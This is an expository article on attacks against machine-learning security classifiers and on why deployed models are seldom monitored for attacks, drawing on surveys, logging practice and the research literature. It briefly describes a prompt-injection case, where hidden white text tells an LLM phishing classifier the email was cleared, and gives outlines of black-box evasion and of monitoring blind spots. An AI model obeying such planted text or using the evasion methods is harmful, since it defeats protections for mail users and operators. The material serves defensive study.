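# Logging and alerting for machine-learning classifiers in security roles, and the gap between research attacks and recorded incidents

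## Security classifiers and how they are attacked

A security classifier is a machine-learning model whose output helps decide whether to allow, block or examine something that an adversary may have made. Such models separate spam and phishing from ordinary email, malicious programs from harmless ones, and logins by thieves from logins by the account's owner. Banks and government offices use them to compare the face in front of a phone camera with the photograph on a driving licence. AI laboratories run misuse classifiers on their models' prompts and outputs to find forbidden uses. In all these jobs, someone may gain from a wrong answer and can try to cause one.

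Researchers have studied attacks on machine-learning classifiers for more than twenty years, under the name adversarial machine learning. They demonstrated attacks on spam filters in 2004. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the number of works published in the field from 2021 to July 2024 at more than 11,000. There are far fewer recorded attacks, meaning attacks by real adversaries on systems in use. Such attacks may be rare, or they may happen without anyone keeping the records that would reveal them. Telling which is true requires knowing what a classifier does with an input and what trace a wrong answer leaves.

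### From attachment to action

An email scanner has to open an attached document and extract information from it before a model can assess it. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a scanner with a separate analyser for each file type. The analyser parses the document, looks for common attack patterns, extracts any macros (small programs inside an Office file) and undoes attempts to disguise their code. This produces the features, or measurements, that the model uses.

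*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for malware research, lists all the features for one such system, which represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. These cover the file's size, how random its bytes look, how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 telling strings or patterns appear, and the details of its digital signature. 88 of the numbers record errors and warnings from parsing the file, since malicious programs often don't parse cleanly. Most of these features don't apply to PDFs or Android apps, so the system uses only 696 numbers for those files.

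The model turns the features into a score, which is higher the more the file resembles the malware in the training data. The operator picks a threshold, and scores above it lead to action. A lower threshold stops more malware but also more harmless files. Joyce and colleagues report that their detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set at the threshold where it also flagged 1% of the harmless files. They note that many malware detectors have to flag less than 0.1% of harmless files. Meeting that limit requires a higher threshold, which lets more malware through.

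A classifier's output can trigger more than one level of action. Microsoft's email filter writes a "spam confidence level" into the headers of each message it handles. Level 1 marks a clean message, which usually lands in the inbox. Level 5 usually means spam or phishing, and the message goes to the junk folder or to quarantine, depending on the customer's settings. Level 9 means high confidence, and the filter quarantines the message by default.

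The model is also rarely the only detector. Google ran its new scanner in parallel with the older ones, and a decision engine combined their results into one verdict. An attacker who fools the model may therefore still fail. But an investigator can't tell from the final verdict alone which component went wrong.

### The error that nobody notices

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier treats as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it treats as harmless. For email, Microsoft describes a false positive as a legitimate message that was blocked and a false negative as a malicious message that was delivered.

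Operators usually hear about false positives because someone was expecting the blocked file. The supplier rings to ask about the invoice, or somebody looks in the quarantine folder. False negatives are harder to notice. The malicious attachment gets a low score and arrives like any other, so the recipient has no reason to complain. If the scanner keeps a record at all, the entry looks like those for millions of harmless files. The error is discovered only if the recipient grows suspicious, the malware sets off another defence, or somebody checks the file again with a better tool.

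Joyce and colleagues did the last of these on a large scale. Each day from September 2023 to December 2024, they collected files submitted for the first time to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through about 70 antivirus products. They looked each file up again 90 or more days later and took its label from the newer scan. In 6,315 cases, no product detected anything at first, but in a scan at least 30 days later, at least five products with no known ties to each other detected the file, which was enough to count it as malicious.

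The 6,315 files don't give a miss rate, because the dataset takes fixed quotas of each kind of file and doesn't mirror the traffic of any real network. The number of missed files could also be higher, because the dataset counts a file as benign if no product detected it at the later scan. That would include any malware that every product still missed, and nobody knows how much of it there is. In retrospective rescoring, an operator applies the same method to its own traffic by running a corrected model over past inputs to find what the old one missed, which is possible only if those inputs were stored.

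### Ways to cause a wrong answer

*Evasion* means shaping an input so that a deployed classifier gives the wrong answer, without changing the classifier itself. For example, a spammer can pad a message with words common in legitimate mail until its spam score falls below the threshold.

*Poisoning* means tampering with training data or feedback so that the trained model makes errors. For example, a spammer might send junk full of ordinary business vocabulary. Recipients mark it as spam, the operator retrains the filter on their reports, and the filter starts to block genuine business mail. These false positives appear some time after the attack, in messages the attacker never touched.

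*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained an imitation of the email protection sold by the company Proofpoint, then used what they learned from the imitation to get past the real system. The copy let them do their experimenting out of the company's sight. (The vocabulary varies. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, call this model stealing, and keep "extraction" for working out how a model is built.)

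Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and training data. Joyce and colleagues published their trained classifiers with the feature data and training code, so anyone who wanted to defeat one of those models could inspect it and test changes to a file on a private copy. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. For example, an attacker might open a mailbox, send it many versions of a malicious file, and note which ones arrive. Some systems return a numerical score, while others return only the final decision, which gives the attacker less information. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a *gray-box attack*, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design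 but not its parameters.

*Prompt injection* is an attack on a language model used as a classifier, in which the attacker places text in the input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The operator writes an instruction ("decide whether this email is phishing") and software joins the email to it, so the model receives trusted and untrusted words as one text. An attacker might add a line in white type at the foot of the email, telling the model that the security team has already cleared the message. As with evasion, the model marks a malicious email as safe, but the attacker needs no mathematics.

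A *threat model* combines such assumptions into a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can afford. Grosse and colleagues write that academic threat models usually cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that cost should be included too, because people carry out an attack only when they expect it to bring in more than it costs.

### What counts as an attack on a classifier

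Many attacks that involve AI do not target a model. A phishing email written by a chatbot is an attack made with AI, but it is an attack on a classifier only if the criminal also shapes it to get past one. A deepfake shown to an identity-check camera is both. Breaking into the server that runs a model is neither, and Vassilev and colleagues leave it to the older taxonomies of cyberattacks.

They also leave out ordinary inaccuracy, meaning failures that would occur with no adversary trying to exploit the model. The distinction is clear in principle but much harder to draw in a working system, because a malicious file with a low score looks the same whether someone designed it to evade the model or the model simply misjudged it. The EMBER2024 test set contains 2,709 files from 75 malware families that do not appear in the training data. Joyce and colleagues mixed these files with harmless ones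 and found that their detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, compared with more than 0.99 on the whole test set. Part of that drop comes from proportions, since malware was half of the whole test set and under 1% of the mixture. The malware was also new to the detector, and the people who wrote it may never have thought about machine learning.

The same doubt applies to the 6,315 files that 70 products missed. Joyce and colleagues call them evasive, and many may be, but every product can miss a file either because somebody tested it against them beforehand or because nothing like it had been seen before. Neither the file's score nor its later label shows which happened, but context sometimes can. If one account sends a hundred slightly different versions of the same file in an afternoon, that is unlikely to be an accident.

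### Events, logs, alerts and incidents

Security staff have a standard vocabulary for such context, starting with the term "event". *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as an attempt to log in. A scanner scoring an attachment is therefore an event. It lasts a fraction of a second and is lost unless something records it.

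A log is a record of events kept for later examination. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) describes a log as made up of entries, each with information about one event. For the scanner, an entry might hold the time, the account, the score and the action taken.

An alert is a notice that someone needs to act, triggered by a rule or model applied to the logs. It saves staff from reading every log entry to find problems. The rule might be as simple as a count of blocked attachments per account.

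A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources and lets security staff search them. An alert rule can then look for a combination of entries, such as the scanner's entry for an attachment, one from the laptop that opened it, and one from the server that the laptop then contacted. But a SIEM covers only the logs it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes an organisation that connects 10 of its 12 directory servers and so has a blind spot at the other two. A classifier whose decisions never reach the SIEM is the same kind of blind spot.

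The Australian Signals Directorate also uses "false negative" for a SIEM's failure to raise an alert during a real attack, and "false positive" for an alert raised when there is no attack. An attack can therefore be missed twice, first when the scanner passes the file and again when the SIEM raises no alert.

Calling an event an incident requires a judgement about harm. The US legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use covers any occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system. It also covers occurrences that break or threaten to break laws or security policies. Staff often need to analyse a suspicious event further to decide whether it meets this definition. An *AI security incident* is narrower because the harm must result from damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability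 of an AI system. One example is an attacker disguising a ransomware attachment to get it past the scanner, after which it locks a company's files. If the recipient deletes the attachment unread, the scanner has failed just as badly, but this is not an AI security incident because no harm followed.

### A scanner with one attacker

In a hypothetical mail service, 100,000 accounts each send 100 attachments a day, so the scanner makes 10 million decisions a day. (Google said Gmail's scanner was handling more than 300 billion attachments a week in 2020, roughly four thousand times this rate.) One account belongs to an attacker, and all 100 of its attachments are attack inputs, variants of one malicious file sent to a second mailbox to find out which get through. All other attachments are harmless.

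Attacks make up 100 of the 10 million inputs, a base rate of one in 100,000. At 100 tries a day, the attacker could make 1,000 queries in ten days, about as many as the published black-box techniques need. The variants that get through are false negatives that raise no alert, and correctly blocking the others gives nobody a reason to look further.

Grouping the same decisions by account shows that one account sent only attacks and the other 99,999 sent none. Stateful detection, which looks for attacks across a sequence of inputs instead of in each input alone, is easy here if the operator has logged which account sent each attachment, including the attachments that the scanner let through.

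## Why many deployed models are not monitored for attacks

Interviews with practitioners suggest that few organisations monitor their models for attacks at all, although recording which account sent each attachment is not technically difficult. Much of the evidence comes from two studies with small samples, published in 2020 and 2023, and practice may have changed since.

### What practitioners told interviewers

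For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, and most of the others in healthcare, government, consulting or banking. The sample included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

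Of the 28 organisations, three said that they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said that they didn't, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Kumar and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure these systems. The figures would agree if they counted the three non-answers as a no, but they don't explain the difference. Two of their other tables add up to 29 instead of 28, so "nearly all" is a safer summary than a percentage.

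Kumar and colleagues write that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems, though they give no count. They also write that these systems were "illegible" to security analysts. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of such attacks. One analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

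Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Some checked that their deployed models still performed well and several did no monitoring, but none reported monitoring for attacks. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place.

Mink and colleagues recruited their participants on Upwork, a freelancing site, and left security out of the job advertisement to avoid attracting only people who cared about it. The participants built systems such as sales forecasts, property valuations and transcription services. Two listed defence work, but none of those who disclosed their field mentioned malware, spam or fraud detection. It is not very surprising that nobody monitors a sales forecast for attacks, and it may be sensible, because few outsiders can send it data. Grosse and colleagues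 suggested in 2023 that practitioners may be only modestly concerned about attacks because companies give outsiders little access to their models.

That excuse does not apply to a spam filter, because anyone with an email account can send it input. The older study is therefore more informative about security classifiers. Even if all three organisations that answered yes were cybersecurity firms, about seven of the ten such firms in the sample were not securing their own models.

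### Newer surveys

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent survey of monitoring in general. Of the 91 practitioners surveyed in 11 countries, 77% said they monitored their systems in production. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in production had no monitoring. The results may not conflict, since someone who monitors one model out of five can truthfully say they monitor their systems.

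Respondents mainly monitored model performance, response time, use of computing resources, and drift (changes in the data a model receives). Some also looked for adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and some used a SIEM, but Naveed and colleagues don't say how many. Security made up 8% of the monitoring priorities respondents chose, compared with 12% for performance. Naveed and colleagues found more attack monitoring than Mink and colleagues did, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

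*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, which found no evidence that company security policies dealt properly with attacks on models. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited some of it at a conference in 2023, so the survey is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

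DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official UK survey with fieldwork from August to December 2025, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices to manage its risks. Such a practice might only be a rule about what staff may paste into a chatbot, so the share that monitors a model for attacks is probably much lower.

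A security team can't monitor a model that it doesn't know about. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that 78% of organisations now use AI in their security work, up from 50% in 2025, and that 63% reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45%. Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports that 63% of respondents could not see where AI was running or what it could reach, up from 56%. Backslash sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in that problem, and its summary is about coding assistants and AI agents more than classifiers.

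None of these surveys includes the question Mink and colleagues asked, so the change since 2023 has not been measured. Performance monitoring is now common, at least among survey respondents, but there is no comparable evidence that attack monitoring is common.

It is easier to establish why models are not monitored than how many are not. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, collects many of the reasons. It draws on 87 papers and on three 2025 workshops that brought together about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. It deals mainly with generative AI, but most of the obstacles apply to malware scanners too.

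### Labels that arrive late or never

To measure accuracy, an operator must compare the model's outputs with the correct labels. After deployment, these labels are often delayed, costly or unavailable, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. For a malware scanner, the delay can be months. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting labels for their dataset. An operator measuring this week's accuracy therefore has to use labels that are incomplete or partly wrong.

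Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider missing labels a major problem. Of the monitoring difficulties respondents described, 40% concerned extra work and cost, 31% concerned setup, and only 8% concerned data quality and availability, the category that includes missing labels. However, only about a third of the participants answered the question, and probably few of them had worked on security. Among the business goals participants gave for using machine learning, 10% were risk management and fraud detection and 1% were security and compliance.

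Many ordinary predictions get labels automatically, but missed attacks do not. For example, a company can check a sales forecast at the end of the month, when it knows its actual sales.

Some operators rely on complaints instead. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study investigated a model's behaviour when the client noticed errors, and 9% of respondents in Naveed and colleagues' study relied on user feedback. Complaints mostly reveal false positives, so an operator who relies only on them will have many reasons to raise the threshold and almost none to lower it.

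### Averages that hide a small attack

Large machine-learning platforms have had monitoring for years. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) described a typical production system, using Uber's and Google's platforms as references. One component monitored the model's performance so that engineers could retrain it when real-world data had moved away from the training data. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine-learning operations, also describes continuous monitoring mainly as performance tracking. Among tools, Naveed and colleagues' respondents most often mentioned Prometheus, which collects measurements over time, and Grafana, which charts them.

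Charts like these can show that a model has become worse for everybody. They are poor at showing that one person has learned to get past it. In the hypothetical mail service described earlier, the scanner makes 10 million decisions a day and 100 of the attachments are attacks. Suppose that it blocks all 100 on Monday and lets all 100 through on Tuesday. Tuesday then has 100 more errors, and accuracy falls by

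100 / 10,000,000 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points.

Suppose also that the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless attachments, or about 10,000 a day. Accuracy is then 99.9% on Monday and 99.899% on Tuesday. Even if the errors were independent and the mail stayed the same, the daily count of false positives would typically vary by about 100 (roughly the square root of 10,000) by chance, which is as large as the effect of the attack. Real mail also changes from day to day. If a payroll company adopts a new template and the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, the scanner makes 1,000 extra errors, ten times as many as the attacker caused.

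This calculation understates the operator's problem because it assumes that every attachment is correctly labeled. Without labels for the missed attacks, the operator counts all 100 as correct decisions, and measured accuracy doesn't fall at all. Checking a random sample by hand helps little, because a daily sample of 10,000 attachments would contain none of the attacks on about nine days out of ten.

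Recall, the share of attacks that the classifier catches, drops from 100% on Monday to zero on Tuesday. An operator would easily notice this drop on a chart, but calculating recall requires knowing which inputs were attacks.

Drift detection doesn't need labels because it compares the inputs themselves. One common method that Naveed and colleagues list is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a feature such as file size, it calculates the share of files below each possible value on two different days, then takes the largest gap between the two days' shares at any value. If each day has 10 million files, swapping 100 ordinary files for 100 attacks can change that gap by at most 0.001 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, the test reports a difference only when the gap exceeds about 0.06 points. The attacker would have to send roughly 6,000 files a day, all unusual in the same feature,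 to cause a gap that large alone.

Mink and colleagues point out that ordinary metrics may reveal attacks that significantly change a model's performance, as poisoning can, or that require many interactions with it. They expect subtler evasion to go unnoticed. Metrics also reveal an attack only after the damage has begun.

### Two teams, each counting on the other

People who know what an attack looks like could design better monitoring charts, but they often don't work with the people who build the charts. A data scientist at a bank told Mink and colleagues that the security team was "relatively isolated" and had never worked with the data scientist on a project. Only one of the study's 21 participants had a dedicated team for attacks on models. When asked who was responsible for defending the models, others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of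 the company.

The data scientists counted on the security team, but many of the security staff whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against manipulation because large companies had released them.

Misunderstandings also persist more easily when nobody involved has the relevant knowledge. One of Mink and colleagues' participants worked at a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, but believed that an attacker would need to break into the company's internal systems to evade a model. That was wrong, since a black-box attack needs only the access that the company was already giving its users.

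Kakkad and colleagues report that education or work experience in security was associated with greater concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. That would fit the pattern, but 12 people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result for experience in machine learning only narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance.

### Model events that never reach the SIEM

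The teams also use separate tools. When a program starts on an office computer, the operating system can log the event and forward it to the SIEM, where analysts may notice that the program is unusual. Kumar and colleagues found no equivalent routine for machine-learning systems and proposed that developers log important model events in a format a SIEM can import.

A dashboard can't easily replace a log of individual decisions. It might show that an email scanner blocked 10,000 attachments on Tuesday, with a median response time of 40 milliseconds. But an analyst investigating an infected laptop needs the entry for one attachment, including who sent it and what score it received. If the data team kept only totals, nobody can recover that entry.

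Connecting the two systems takes work that perhaps neither team planned for. Integration problems made up 21% of the difficulties in Naveed and colleagues' survey, and participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained about logging across distributed infrastructure. A single verdict on an attachment may involve a file parser, a model and a decision engine on different servers, each with its own records, if any. Unless they share an identifier for the attachment, an investigator has to match the records by time, which is impractical at more than 100 attachments a second.

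More data also means more alerts. Naveed and colleagues' respondents said alert thresholds were hard to set and complained of fatigue from false alarms. A security team that already has too many alerts has little reason to ask for a new source of them, especially one it doesn't know how to interpret.

### The cost and risk of keeping inputs

Investigating a missed attack often requires the input itself. If attachments average 500 kilobytes, the hypothetical mail service receives 5 terabytes of them a day. Keeping them all for 90 days would take 450 terabytes, excluding backups, while keeping a one-kilobyte log entry per decision would take less than one terabyte. Many operators could afford to store the log entries but not the attachments.

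Naveed and colleagues' respondents mentioned the strain of storage and the cost of computing and labelling. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that suppliers have little incentive to build it unless customers will pay for it. Monitoring also competes with work whose benefits are easier to see. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that project schedules were too short to leave time or energy for security defences.

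Privacy is another reason not to keep attachments. They include payslips and medical letters, and a store of them would attract thieves. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. The easiest way to meet such duties is to delete each attachment after scanning, but then the operator can't rescore it later.

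### Buyers who expect the supplier to watch

Many organisations don't run their own classifier. Ten of the 28 that Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms and platforms. That is reasonable, but few buyers check. In the DSIT survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large businesses did.

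Even a conscientious supplier sees only part of an attack. It may see a hundred similar files arrive from one account, but it doesn't see the buyer's laptop contact a suspicious server after someone opens one of them. The buyer can see that connection but may never learn the file's score. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) concludes that no single party can see every sign of harm, so thorough detection requires several parties to monitor. Rao and colleagues cite work making a similar point, that AI developers don't know how customers use a model unless the companies that deploy it monitor that use and report it to them.

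Contracts and commercial secrecy can stop that exchange. Participants in the NIST workshops also noted a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one was unsure where to report a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary software vulnerability.

### Operators who do watch closely

These reasons do not apply equally to every organization. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that providers of AI systems use several layers of automated detection. One advantage of a large platform is that it can run several detectors together, as Google did with its attachment scanner and older detectors. When two detectors disagree about a file, engineers have a reason to examine it even if nobody has complained.

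The clearest exception in the interviews was a defence contractor, whom Mink and colleagues call P07, the only participant with colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security. P07 said that the team took attacks into account because "we see it all the time", and that it had to convince its own data suppliers that the danger was real. Even so, Mink and colleagues did not count P07 as monitoring models for attacks.

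Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences an organisation used depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Operators who don't monitor their models are unlikely to record any attacks, and with none on record they see no reason to start monitoring.

A security vendor can justify monitoring its models more easily than most companies can. It sells attack detection, so it can lose a customer if it misses an attack. Its analysts already study new malware and can supply labels that a retailer or hospital would have to buy. It can also compare an unusual file from one customer with similar files from others, and spread the cost of this work across many customers. P07 said the work takes three or four very expensive specialists and costs millions of dollars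 a year in total. That is more than most buyers of a classifier could justify spending to monitor it themselves.

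## What research attacks demonstrate and what they assume

Few operators look for attacks on their models, so most evidence about such attacks comes from researchers' experiments. A typical evasion experiment starts with a trained classifier and a set of test inputs that it labels correctly. The researchers alter each input within a fixed limit and report the attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the classifier mislabels. For a black-box attack, they usually also report how many queries it needed.

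*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the same measurement from the defender's side. A model counts as robust if it still labels a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly. This became the standard measure for neural networks largely through work on images, and it is unclear how well it applies to classifiers such as spam filters.

### Why researchers limit the change

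In the usual formulation, x is the input, written as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The value of p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, size is the largest change to any single number. With p = 2, it is straight-line distance, and with p = 0, it is the count of numbers that changed. For a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 255, a limit of ε = 8 with p = ∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to 8 steps.

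A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to adjust each number to increase the loss. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known procedure, projected gradient descent. It takes a small step in the direction given by the gradient, pulls the result back if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient. Score-based attacks estimate it from the model's scores, which takes many queries, or use the scores to train an imitation of the model. Decision-based attacks use only the final label.

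The limit ensures that the altered input keeps the same correct label as the original. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) includes this requirement in its formal definition of an adversarial example. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after every pixel is shifted by 8 steps, so a small ε guarantees the correct label is unchanged without anyone having to check.

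An attacker who alters malware has to keep it working, but doesn't have to hide the changes from a human viewer. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that a file either does something malicious or it doesn't. A password stealer with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to a criminal as one with 10, provided it still steals passwords. But even a small change can stop a file from opening if it corrupts one of the fixed markers or checksums that many formats contain. The attacker also can't adjust a detector's features directly. One edit to a program may shift dozens of the 2,568 numbers that the EMBER2024 detector uses, and some combinations of those numbers may not correspond to any working program.

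Phishing pages fall somewhere in between. The victim sees the page, so it has to resemble the site it imitates, but the attacker can change much of the underlying code without changing what appears on the screen.

Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes anyway, because the count helps them compare defences. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort.

### What 88 papers tested

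Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that the four top computer security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 about attacks on machine-learning models or defences against such attacks, and two reviewers read each one independently. Only 24 of the 88 were mainly about defences.

Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks. Some other common models, such as decision trees, have no gradient to compute. Images were the test data in 63% of the papers, and few papers covered security classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues put the share on malware, phishing or intrusion detection at 5%, but their own list shows five papers with malware data and two with phishing pages, which is already 8%.

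About 80% of the papers attacked a model on its own, without the software that would surround it in use, and about 80% used no model from a deployed product. None tested a system that hides its workings and decisions from ordinary users. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author at Meta, describe one such system, Facebook's spam defences. These check first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then check the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to use the trial and error that black-box attacks depend on.

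Papers rarely state what an attack would cost in money. Among them, 27% did not mention cost, and 57% measured some kind of cost, usually queries for an attack or lost performance for a defence. Only three gave a figure in money. One listed prices for the light projectors its attack needed, some of which cost a few hundred dollars, and the other two calculated that their queries to commercial services would cost a few dollars. In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said that none of these measurements included human work. Some newer papers report how much computing an attack needs. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), for example, reports about 76 hours of GPU time for one poisoning attack.

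The review stops at 2021, when research habits were already changing. Images featured in more than 75% of the 2019 papers but only 50% of the 2021 papers, and the share that measured costs rose from under 30% to over 60%. But research on newer systems has some of the same problems. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews 34 works on attacks against AI research agents and related search systems. Of these, 56% used simulated or offline data, and together they used more than ten incompatible measures of success. Only five were dedicated to proposing defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) plausibly attributes this imbalance to the fact that academics can demonstrate a weakness in a laboratory, but fixing it may mean redesigning a production system they don't control.

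### Four perfect scores in a phishing contest

Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest and found that the number of queries, though convenient, was a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors, each of which returned a probability that a page was phishing. Contestants had 42 days to alter the code so that the pages looked the same but scored below 0.1 on every detector. They could try as often as they liked, but the ranking depended on both evasions and queries. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions.

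| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 | Domain expertise, two people |
| Second | 343 | 41 | Domain expertise |
| Third | 608 | 12 | Domain expertise, one person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

Domain expertise here means knowing how web pages work rather than how neural networks work. The winners' attack used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed attack, but it may have taken much more time. Two people working for 42 days would be 84 person-days, compared with at most 12 for the third-placed contestant. Nobody knows how many hours either spent, because the organisers recorded only submissions.

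The winners said they first planned a model extraction attack, which needs many queries, but changed their minds after seeing how few the leader had used. Their total was low partly because of the scoring. A criminal with free queries might prefer the fourth team's approach, which probably took little human effort. But queries also take time and leave traces. At 100 attachments a day, the rate in the hypothetical mail service, one account would need four days for 320 queries and 100 days for 9,982.

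The same competition had a malware version in 2020, where simple techniques also did well. The best defence stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers used an already well-known method to get all 50 of their samples past every detector, including that one.

### Access that attackers may not have

The contestants could query the detectors freely and see exact scores, which real attackers often can't do. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners in 2023 what outsiders could do with their AI systems, and compared the answers with what published attacks require. The six kinds of attack they covered were evasion, poisoning, model extraction, backdoors (poisoning that makes a model err whenever a chosen pattern appears), membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and attribute inference (working out a sensitive property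 of that data).

All six attacks were possible against some of the participants' systems. Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6% of cases and for white-box evasion in 4.1%. A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs.

Grosse and colleagues also used earlier surveys of the research to compare the number of queries systems allow with the number attacks need. About 19% of participants didn't answer the question about queries.

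| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

They conclude that researchers assume too many queries, since most evasion papers use a number in a range that few practitioners reported. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, and about 29% of the systems allow at least 100 queries. Attacks that need fewer than 100 would still be a significant advance, because they could work on another 15.5% of systems.

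Poisoning research also tends to assume that attackers have a lot of access. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker tampers with 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three with more than 30%. Yet 71.6% of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data. An attacker could still tamper with the data before the company collects it. Among participants whose finished dataset was closed to outsiders, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources.

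These answers describe AI systems in general, and only 13.7% of participants worked at cybersecurity companies. Participants could report only the routes they knew about, so real exposure may be higher, and it almost certainly is for an email filter, which takes input from anyone.

Eykholt and colleagues examine one paper in more detail, *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (2023), which presents an attack on a model that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the full model and all or part of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get hold of a model that the IT department presumably runs. They also calculate that knowing 30% of one week's log means knowing about 24,700 accesses, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140. The figure of 140 is a low estimate, since one patient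 may generate several accesses, but even ten per patient would make only 1,400. Someone in the IT department might know the whole log, but that person could probably bypass the model.

### A demonstration on Gmail

White-box access is sometimes plausible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see the model and the systems are not built for them to query. But outsiders could see one of the models in Gmail's attachment scanner, because Google had published it.

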